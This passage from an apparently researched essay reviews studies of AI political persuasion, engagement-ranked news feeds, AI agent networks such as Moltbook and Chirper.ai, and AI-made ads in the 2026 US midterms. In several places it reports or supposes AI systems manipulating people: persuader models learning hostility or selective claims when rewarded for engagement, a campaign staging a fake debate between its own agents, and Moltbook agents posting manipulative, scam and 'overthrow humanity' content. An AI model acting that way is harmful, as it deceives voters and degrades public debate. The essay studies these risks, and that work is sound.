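| What the judge heard | Correct beforehand | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two debaters, one on each side | 63% | 70% |

An unopposed adviser could lead judges toward the right or the wrong answer, and one who argued for the wrong answer made them much less accurate. When an opponent also argued, judges changed their answers less often and ended up somewhat more accurate than they began. Judges with mainstream beliefs clearly did better with opposing advisers than with a single one, but for sceptics the benefit was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

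This is encouraging about false claims, with some reservations. One debater always argued for the true answer, both could cite reference sources, and the judges heard two sets of arguments instead of one. Neither debater had been trained to persuade this audience. An argument about how high taxes should be may have no correct answer for the judges to move toward. Nobody appears to have exposed the same voters to AI campaigners for two rival candidates yet, let alone retrained those campaigners against each other.

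A smaller study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), found an effect in the same direction on how far people's opinions move. After talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% of people changed their opinion, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

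*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes conversations in which a second AI agent objects to what the persuader says. As the title indicates, people tend to change their minds when the second agent does. A campaign that controlled both agents could stage a debate in which the critic gives in, which would look like competition without providing any of its protection.

Real rivals can also warn voters about each other's chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice before a conversation, explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The notice cut attitude change by about 48%. Adding which side the model would argue for had no detectable further effect.

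The warning worked about equally well across topics. In the experiment that compared factual with emotional appeals, there was no sign that it worked against only one type. It did not reduce people's general trust in AI. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If it simply makes people harder to persuade, it would hurt an honest campaign as much as a dishonest one.

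### A separate message for each listener

Many people's greatest fear about AI campaigning is that a language model can write a different message for every voter. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that most scholars think such targeting works, although it depends on the disputed assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message.

The measured gains from personalising messages are small. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, from telling the model what a person thought and why, to training it on people's age, gender, politics and other details. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points of attitude change, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

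Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In a conversation, the model can already adapt to the listener by answering objections as they come up, so a demographic profile may add little.

These experiments tailored the arguments but kept the position fixed. A persuader that promised a tax cut to one voter and a new hospital to the next would also be changing what voters get. The small gains from personalised arguments therefore can't be used to predict the effect of the private promises that the spatial theory warns about. They do suggest that a campaign with one position and one good argument for it would lose little to a rival that rewrote its argument for each voter.

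### Listeners who can leave

A persuader trained only to change minds, with its position fixed, would probably learn to send long, civil messages containing many claims, but not to check those claims. It would learn this from paid research participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to an unknown campaign's chatbot for that long. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told The Spokesman-Review that, outside experiments, it will be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all.

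Comparisons with ordinary campaigning need the same caution. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted no more than about a minute, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words in response to what the participant wrote. An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found an older model no more persuasive than human campaign messages. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that persuading one voter costs an estimated $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, though traditional methods still reach large numbers of people more easily.

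Most of the effect also fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans* reports that five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even straight after a conversation, according to Science News, the American chatbots seldom moved people enough to change how they planned to vote. A campaign that needs support on polling day would have to reach the same voters several times, and they could end the conversation each time.

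## Human experiments on which content wins clicks and shares

A chatbot in a paid experiment has its listener's attention from the start, but a message on a social network competes with everything else in the feed. The platform chooses what to show partly based on what earlier users clicked, liked and shared. A persuader rewarded for engagement is therefore rewarded for appealing to the people who react, who may not be typical of readers or voters.

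### How likes reorder a list of articles

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site for *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. For each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), the site lists ten articles about the same event, two from outlets of each of five stances: far left, moderate left, centre, moderate right and far right. Readers place their own views on each topic on the same scale.

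A reader first clicks on one article. The chance of choosing a particular article is proportional to

β^(10 − rank) × C,

where rank 1 is the top of the list, β measures how much a higher place helps, and C is the appeal of the article's stance to a reader with that person's views. After reading, the person can "highlight" the article, which means liking or sharing it.

A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η. The site then reorders the list by popularity for the next reader. If η is 0, only clicks count. If η is 100, a click followed by a highlight adds as much popularity as 101 clicks without one.

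The site can also personalise the list by keeping separate popularity scores for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers. A click from outside a group counts for only 1 − λ in that group's list, so everyone sees the same list when λ is 0, and each group's list depends only on its own members when λ is 1.

An active minority can take over a shared list. Leaving aside the effect of position for now, suppose 100 people choose between two articles. Sixty moderate readers click on a centrist article, and 30% of them like it. Forty readers with extreme views click on an article from their own end of the scale, and 50% of them like it.

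| Extra weight for a like (η) | Popularity of the centrist article | Popularity of the extreme article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 240 | 240 |
| 100 | 1,860 | 2,040 |

If a like adds more than 10, the extreme article goes to the top even though most readers preferred the centrist one. Its higher position then brings it extra clicks, some from readers who would otherwise have chosen the centrist article.

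At these rates of liking, however, the extreme minority must make up more than 37.5% of the readers, no matter how much weight the site gives to likes. If the extreme readers were four times as active as the moderates, just over 20% would be enough.

### Two experiments with human readers

D'Ignazi and colleagues' first experiment measured how people behave when articles appear in random order. The 432 US-based participants were 1.09 times as likely to click on an article as on an otherwise identical one just below it. This preference is mild, but over ten places it makes people about twice as likely to click on the top article as on the bottom one.

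Readers also favoured articles that matched their own stance. Centrists chose centrist articles about 40% of the time, and people with extreme views chose articles matching their own about 30% of the time. Random clicking would give each stance 20%.

After clicking, around 50% of far-left readers and 47% of far-right readers said they would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else. The mechanism depends on unequal rates of activity like these, although participants only reported what they would do on a real social network.

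In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists of articles whose order changed as others clicked. Some saw a neutral list, which counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. Others saw an engagement-driven list, with full personalisation and a weight of 100 on likes and shares. Each version ran three times per topic, with about 250 readers per run. The table shows the average rank of each kind of article, with 1 at the top.

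| List | Far left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, seen by everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Engagement-driven, seen by the left | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Engagement-driven, seen by centrists | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Engagement-driven, seen by the right | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Centrist articles ranked near the top of the neutral list. On the engagement-driven lists, they ranked below partisan articles for both left-wing and right-wing readers. Far-right articles ranked first for right-wing readers, but moderate-left articles still ranked above far-left ones for left-wing readers.

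Clicks followed the same pattern. Left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more under the engagement-driven ranking, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. The average clicked article was further from the centre on all four topics, though the difference on climate change could have been due to chance. The gap between what the left and the right read grew on every topic except gender policies.

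Each reader's list depended on earlier readers' clicks, so the statistical evidence is a little weaker than it would be with the same number of independent readers. The results held when the researchers grouped consecutive clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but three runs per topic are too few to compare whole runs.

The experiment switched on personalisation and the reward for likes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, which predicted the human results well, both mattered, but personalisation had the larger effect. In a shared list, clicks from other groups keep centrist articles near the top, and personalisation removes those clicks.

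The experiment also measured only what people read, not whether their opinions changed. The articles were fixed, so no writer could respond to the ranking. "Extreme" here refers to the outlet's stance, so an article from a far-right outlet counts as extreme even if it is calm and accurate.

Real feeds also show how many likes a post already has. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) added randomly assigned like and share counts to the articles on the site for 204 new readers. The articles with the most likes got 21% of clicks, and those with the fewest got 7.2%. By comparison, the article at the top of the list got 17.8%, and the one at the bottom got 7.8%. The researchers had exaggerated the differences between the counts to make them easier to notice, so the effect may be smaller on a real platform. Still, likes from an active minority can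 attract other readers by moving an article up the list and by making it look popular.

### When counting likes favours the middle

Counting likes does not in itself favour extreme content. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) developed the theory that these experiments test. In its model, readers' beliefs about some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, form a bell curve around the truth, and so do the positions that articles take. Readers like only articles close to their own belief, and those with more extreme beliefs are more likely to give a like at all.

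In Germano and colleagues' model, clicks cluster around the truth when only clicks count. As likes gain weight, the clicks split into two groups, one on each side of the truth. In a simulation, raising the weight on likes from 0 to 100 made the average distance between the truth and the articles people clicked 50% larger. They call this distance "misinformation". Their model therefore treats an extreme position as a false claim, which makes sense for the benefits of a vaccine but not for how high taxes should be.

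The effect reverses if all readers are equally likely to like what they read. People near the middle are the most numerous, so most likes go to articles near the truth, and giving likes more weight moves clicks toward those articles. Germano and colleagues expect this for entertainment and other non-political topics. They cite a study of more than 10 million Facebook users in which shares of political news came disproportionately from the two ends of the spectrum, while shares of sport and entertainment did not.

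The outcome therefore depends on how many people hold extreme views and how active they are. In the simplest version of the model, nobody at the exact centre ever likes an article. At one standard deviation from the centre, 39% of people would like a suitable article, and at two standard deviations, 86% would. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured a much smaller difference in activity.

On a bell curve, people two standard deviations from the centre are only about a seventh as common as people at the centre. If they liked 50% of what they read and centrists liked 35%, their activity would not make up for their small numbers, and giving likes more weight would probably favour the middle. In the experiments, however, participants' views on the four topics clustered toward the two ends, so a modest difference in activity could have a large effect.

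Germano and colleagues also tested for the effect outside the laboratory. In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to give more weight to shares, comments and reactions, and to what users' friends did. The researchers compared Italians who used the internet to form political opinions with those who did not, before and after the change. The first group became about five percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate categories, where the average for the whole sample was 36%. Their hostility toward other parties, relative to their own, rose by about 0.12 standard deviations.

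The timing fits the theory, but the survey did not record whether people used Facebook. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the campaign may have affected people who followed it online differently from those who watched it on television.

### Hostility on real feeds

A post can also win attention through its tone. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) linked hostility toward the other political side to higher engagement on Facebook and Twitter in the years before the 2020 US election. The data could not show whether hostility caused the engagement or who shared the posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues later provided better evidence of causation with a field experiment, in which reducing users' exposure to toxic content lowered their engagement.

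Even so, a hostile post might do well simply because people follow hostile accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, separated the effect of whom users follow from the effect of the platform's ranking. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and compared them with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by retweeting, replying or lingering for two minutes.

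The algorithm selected more tweets that were emotional or hostile toward the other side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose, and they said its tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger, partisanship and hostility decreased, but content that agreed with the user may have increased. A persuader rewarded for what people say they value would therefore have less reason to be hostile than one rewarded for replies and retweets, though it might still tell people what they already believe.

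Replies are a particularly misleading reward, because people often reply to posts they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* reports that the feed on X (formerly Twitter) favours engaging content that conflicts with many users' own values, especially those of Democrats. This may be because Democrats argue with such posts, and the algorithm responds to their replies by showing them more posts of that kind. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation experimentally. If it is right, a persuader can gain reach by provoking its opponents without persuading any of them.

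### Experiments that changed the feed

Even if engagement ranking spreads hostility, changing the ranking may not make people less hostile. The largest tests, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, found no detectable effect on polarization. In separate experiments, researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and removed political advertisements.

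The changes did affect what people saw and did. Removing reshares, for example, reduced the time people spent on Facebook and increased their exposure to moderate news sources. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months may have been too short for attitudes to change. The experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so they could not measure whether politicians and news outlets would write differently if a platform changed everyone's feed.

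Experiments that target hostile posts more directly have found small effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X for ten days, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. Moving them down narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while moving them up widened it.

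Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The six-month experiment had 9,386 participants and ran during and after the 2024 US election campaign. On average, the alternative rankings reduced the gap in warmth by 1.5 points, about as much as it normally grows in two and a half years. People became warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own.

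Two of the five had statistically significant effects of their own. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and moral outrage. The other added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. Promoting constructive posts without demoting hostile ones had no clear effect, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the version that did both.

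The rankings also had little effect on how much people used the platforms. Each day, participants spent about 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. So a platform could demote hostility without losing much of its audience. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a change by the platforms themselves might have larger effects.

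These experiments measured how the feed affects readers, but a persuader's incentives depend on which messages get engagement, whether or not readers' attitudes change. If an angry post gets more shares without changing anyone's opinion, training on shares will still produce more angry posts.

### The same audience, rewarding in votes or in likes

Most research on how writers respond to likes is theoretical. In the model in *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (Kanik and Hakobyan, 2026), people have fixed opinions but may post a different one because it will be more popular. What they post depends on how divided their audience is.

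Suppose an audience is 40% left-wing, 20% neutral and 40% right-wing, and people like only posts that match their own opinion. A persuader can take a left-wing or a neutral position, and in an election it would face a right-wing rival.

| Position | Likes | Votes against a right-wing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 40% | 50% |
| Neutral | 20% | 60% |

A persuader rewarded for likes should move left, while one rewarded for votes should stay neutral. Left-wing voters prefer a neutral candidate to a right-wing one, so they will vote for the neutral candidate without ever liking its posts. The difference grows if left-wing people are more likely than neutral people to like posts they agree with. If half of left-wing people and a third of neutral people do so, the left-wing position gets likes from 20% of the electorate and the neutral one from about 7%.

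Partisan positions do not always get the most likes. If 60% of the audience were neutral and 20% were on each side, the neutral position would get the most likes as well as the most votes. Kanik and Hakobyan find that chasing likes makes posts more polarized when society is divided and more moderate when it is united. In either case, chasing likes changes how often people express existing opinions but creates no new ones.

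In their model, personalisation can also moderate what people write. If a platform shows neutral posts mainly to neutral people, those posts still get likes, and their writers have less reason to pretend to be partisan. This is compatible with D'Ignazi and colleagues' finding, because readers in that study chose from a fixed set of articles. Personalisation could therefore lead people to write more sincerely even if it makes their reading more partisan.

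A persuader rewarded for votes also has more reason to avoid offending people than one rewarded for shares. Someone insulted by a candidate's message can vote for the rival. On a social network, the same person can only ignore the message or respond to it, and an angry response may help it spread.

Engagement data also leaves out many of the people who decide elections. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' first experiment, at least half the readers of almost every political stance would neither have liked nor shared what they read, and moderates and centrists were the least likely to do either. People who scroll past political news or don't use social media can still vote, but a persuader trained on likes and shares would learn almost nothing about them.

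A campaign may need engagement to reach voters. Suppose a calm post wins 5 votes for every 1,000 readers and an angry one wins 2, but the angry one reaches three times as many people. The angry post then wins 6 votes for every 5 the calm one wins. Rewarding a persuader for votes would make it calmer only if the platform gave angry messages a smaller advantage in reach.

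## AI agents and AI campaign material outside the laboratory

A social network where language models write the posts and vote on them has been running since January 2026. In the same year, American campaigns spent heavily on advertisements made with AI. Neither was designed as an experiment, so both are harder to interpret than the studies discussed so far, but they show what AI persuaders produce outside researchers' control.

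### How Moltbook works

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that resembles Reddit, opened on 27 January 2026. Agents write posts, comment on them and vote them up or down, and the votes an agent receives add up to a score called karma. People may watch but not post. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. But *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) counted only about 121,000 agents that posted anything in the first 40 days.

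An agent joins Moltbook when its owner installs a set of instructions. It then fetches a checklist from the site's server, every 30 minutes in the version that ran for most of the period, and follows it by reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents keep no memory between sessions. The site doesn't retrain the underlying models on successful posts the way El and Zou retrained theirs on winning speeches.

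The votes would also make a poor training signal. Posts received 3.16 million upvotes and only 19,340 downvotes, so downvotes were 0.6% of all votes, compared with a typical 10% to 20% on Reddit. Of 6.7 million comments, 97.3% got no upvotes. An agent's karma was almost uncorrelated with its activity (0.05), and the agent with the most karma had written four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a post's length and links barely predict its upvotes. They conclude that votes do not reflect quality, though length and links are rather crude measures of it.

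Changes to the checklist, by contrast, altered behaviour almost at once. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do, their first-day activity fell by 88%. Around 1 March, a new checklist included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. The site had long advised agents to upvote good posts, but they mostly ignored this until it became a step in the checklist. Even then, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. If campaigns ran agents like these, owners' instructions would probably affect the messages more than audience votes would.

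### Whether upvotes change what agents write

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents through the first month and concluded that the agents respond strongly to upvotes. The researchers calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted post. The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and about 35% for those with little.

Chance could produce much of this pattern. If each of an agent's posts is equally likely to be its most popular, then on average a prolific agent will have written about half of its posts after the most popular one, and an agent with three posts will have written a third of them after it. So 35% is about what chance would produce among agents that rarely post. The 60% is above chance, but on 5 February Moltbook began telling agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours, which gave them more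 opportunities to post later in the month.

Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with the personas in their profiles. Among 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts that were less like their persona after their most upvoted post than before it, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But agents seem to drift even without such success. Among those active for at least a week, average similarity fell steadily from the first day to the seventh. Many agents also began minting a digital token, which accounted for 356,389 posts on 9 February alone, and any agent that did so would appear to have abandoned its persona. The measure does not distinguish drift towards extremes from drift away from them, so an agent with a firebrand's persona would count as drifting if it became milder.

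In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) argue that agents drift towards agreeableness, because agreeable posts rise in the rankings and win upvotes, and agents then seek more approval. This is their interpretation, as they report the tone of posts but no test of which tone wins votes. In the first 12 days, 66.6% of posts were neutral, 19.5% positive and 13.9% negative. Anger was the main emotion in only 63 posts out of more than 200,000. The mix hardly varied between communities, and Brach and colleagues attribute it to the training that makes language models agreeable, which would have the same effect without any voting.

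*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analysed 2.9 million posts and found that negative posts averaged 1.54 comments, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. Automated token posts may lower the neutral figure but are unlikely to explain the positive one. A persuader rewarded for comments might therefore learn to be negative even when its whole audience consists of polite language models.

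Replies to negative content mostly calm the discussion. About 30% of them were negative, compared with 20% of all comments, and more than half were neutral. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern for open hostility between agents, with 3.6% of comments hostile under ordinary posts and 13.7% under hostile ones. Hostility on Moltbook spreads to some extent, but most agents that encounter it do not join in.

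### How toxic the agents are

Estimates of toxicity on Moltbook differ too much for any single figure to be safe to quote. In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) devised a five-level scale and had a language model apply it to posts from the first five days. Zerhoudi and colleagues later applied the same scale to a much larger set of posts and comments.

| Label | Jiang and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
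|---|---|---|
| Safe | 73.0% | 39.2% |
| Edgy (irony, mild provocation) | 8.4% | 33.3% |
| Toxic (insults, harassment, hate) | 10.4% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative (fear appeals, demands for obedience) | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Malicious (scams, abuse instructions) | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Political content labelled safe | 39.7% | 0.2% |

The discussions may have changed after the first week, but the last row suggests that the labeling method matters more. It is hard to believe that only one political item in 500 was harmless. Jiang and colleagues had the model read each post, and its labels matched human ones 92% of the time in a sample. Zerhoudi and colleagues gave each item the label of the examples it most resembled, so a dry remark about a government could get the same label as an angry one. Both studies found that political content was less safe than average and made up at most 1.4% of the total.

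By another automatic measure, agents are much less abusive than people. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, report an average toxicity score of 0.013 for Moltbook and 0.108 for human discussions on Reddit. A low score doesn't rule out a fair amount of manipulative content, because a post can demand obedience without insulting anyone. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the most upvoted post read like a coronation speech and treated taking part in the site as an act of loyalty. Attention concentrated on such claims to rule the platform and on promotions for digital currencies. Highly upvoted posts were often highly downvoted too.

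Upvotes and downvotes did little to discourage or encourage harmful content. Ten accounts produced 141,258 of the items that Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious, a fifth of the total. These accounts received only 218 downvotes, but they also received only 80,291 upvotes, fewer than one per harmful item.

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, classified 1% of all posts, and 42% of political ones, as political propaganda. Their definition includes slogans and calls to action that aim to mobilise people, so it would probably cover most ordinary campaign speeches. Ten agents wrote 24% of the propaganda. Propaganda posts attracted about eight comments each, compared with seven for posts that were neither political nor propaganda, and 69% of the comments on propaganda posts were neither political nor propaganda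 themselves. On this evidence, political propaganda brought agents little extra attention.

### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is an older network of AI agents, modelled on X. Its agents remember their past posts and choose their own actions, so they can respond to one another over time. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied 7 million posts that 32,000 agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024, when the underlying models were much weaker than today's.

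About 31% of the agents posted something toxic at least once, and these agents received more likes, views and comments on average than the others. But when Hashemi and Macy compared each such agent's toxic posts with its other posts, they found that 80% of the agents did slightly better with civil posts, while the other 20% did far better with toxic ones. Most agents trained on their own engagement would therefore learn to stay civil. An owner who ran thousands of agents and copied only the most successful posts might instead end up spreading toxicity, since that minority gained the most from it.

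On Chirper.ai, 64% of the posts with a recognisable political leaning were liberal, 25% were conservative and only 11% were moderate. Moderate posts may be undercounted, because the classifier found no clear leaning in another 102,310 posts that contained political words.

Hashemi and Macy report a polarization score of 0.78 for the network of political agents, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 for human networks. The comparison is shaky because they included only agents with a clear leaning, and 84% of those were liberal, so even an agent that followed others at random would mostly follow liberals. By another measure in the study, agents were much less likely than people to connect with others who shared their politics (0.13 against 0.58). Agents that followed one another also wrote increasingly similar posts over the year, which looks more like convergence within the network than a drift to extremes.

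### People behind the accounts

It is often unclear who wrote a post on Moltbook. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) explains that people must act through AI assistants, but a person can still tell an assistant what to write. In *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026), the journalist Kaitlyn Huamani reported that some people seemed to be posing as agents. Brach and colleagues cite evidence that activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people often prompt the posts. A call to overthrow humanity may therefore be one person's joke, and is weak evidence of what agents do when left alone.

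These networks also lack the competition for scarce votes that drives the spatial model. An agent can upvote every post it reads, so one post's success doesn't take votes from its rivals, and no election follows in which a majority matters. The audience consists of models that were mostly trained in the same way to be agreeable, and the simulations showed that such audiences can shift their positions more readily than people do.

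Most real audiences will include both people and AI agents. Chakraborty and colleagues ran a four-day experiment in which 221 students held online discussions, some with AI agents and some without. The share of students who got no reply was 63% without agents, 27% with generic agents and 21% with agents that had personas. The students' own contributions were also more varied when agents took part. These agents had no candidate to promote, but the result shows that AI participants do not necessarily narrow a discussion or make it more extreme.

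### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent much more on AI material in 2026 than before. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, puts the total at more than 3,000 times that of 2024. The multiple is so large because 2024 spending was at most about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for about 90% of the ads.

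AI-made ads, at $187 million, probably accounted for well under a tenth of final spending on campaign ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* shows that overall spending was already near $2 billion by late May, more than five months before the vote.

Some of these ads were harmless and some were deceptive. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a range from animated satire to sophisticated deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports attack ads that put candidates in compromising situations that never happened. One deepfake showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue, while other campaigns used AI images in place of stock footage.

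By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Disclosure does not determine whether a video is misleading, since an unlabelled AI picture of a wheat field misleads nobody about a candidate and a labelled video can still contain a fabricated speech.

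### Tone, position and automated testing

These counts cover how many ads used AI, who paid for them and whether they were labeled as using AI. They do not compare the tone or policy positions of AI-made ads with those of other ads, so they do not show that AI made campaign messages more extreme.

The way researchers find AI ads would complicate any such comparison. The Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and watched for AI visuals (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Because a shocking deepfake makes the news and a bland ad with a generated background may go unnoticed, the ads on its list are probably more inflammatory than AI-made ads in general. The list also misses text written by language models, such as speeches and fundraising emails, because it leaves no visual trace. El and Zou's experiment was about this kind of material.

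Sponsors also differ, since candidates often leave attacks to allied groups. If those groups adopt AI first, AI-made ads will look more hostile even if using AI didn't change the tone of anyone's ads. A fair test would compare ads by the same sponsor in the same race, and it would need a large sample. If half of ordinary ads were attacks, a comparison of 220 AI videos with 220 others could reliably detect a difference in the share of attack ads only if it were about 13 percentage points or more.

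The evidence on falsehood is a little stronger, because a deepfake of a speech that never took place is necessarily false. But misleading edits and images taken out of context are older than AI, as The Texas Tribune notes. Nobody knows how many of these sponsors would have used them without AI.

The counts also don't show how campaigns chose their messages. Campaigns were testing rival versions of ads and emails on samples of voters long before language models existed. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that more than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly, but regular use could range from correcting grammar to generating a thousand drafts and keeping whichever raises the most money. Only the second resembles the training loops in the experiments. To establish that campaigns do this, researchers would need a campaign's rejected drafts and its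 rule for choosing among them, which the published ad doesn't include.

A looser kind of selection is already visible. Fans of Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California, made AI videos of him and his opponents, often in scenes inspired by comic books, and Pratt shared many of them on his own pages. Supporters can now give a campaign far more material than its staff could produce, and the campaign can share the pieces it likes. If it favours those that are already popular, it selects for engagement much as a ranking algorithm does.

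Voters may limit how far this goes. FiftyPlusOne also points to growing evidence that AI-made ads can backfire, and Andrew Cuomo drew wide criticism for those he ran against Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 race for mayor of New York. A campaign that tested whether its ads won votes might notice such a reaction and drop the ad, but one that counted views could mistake the outrage for success.
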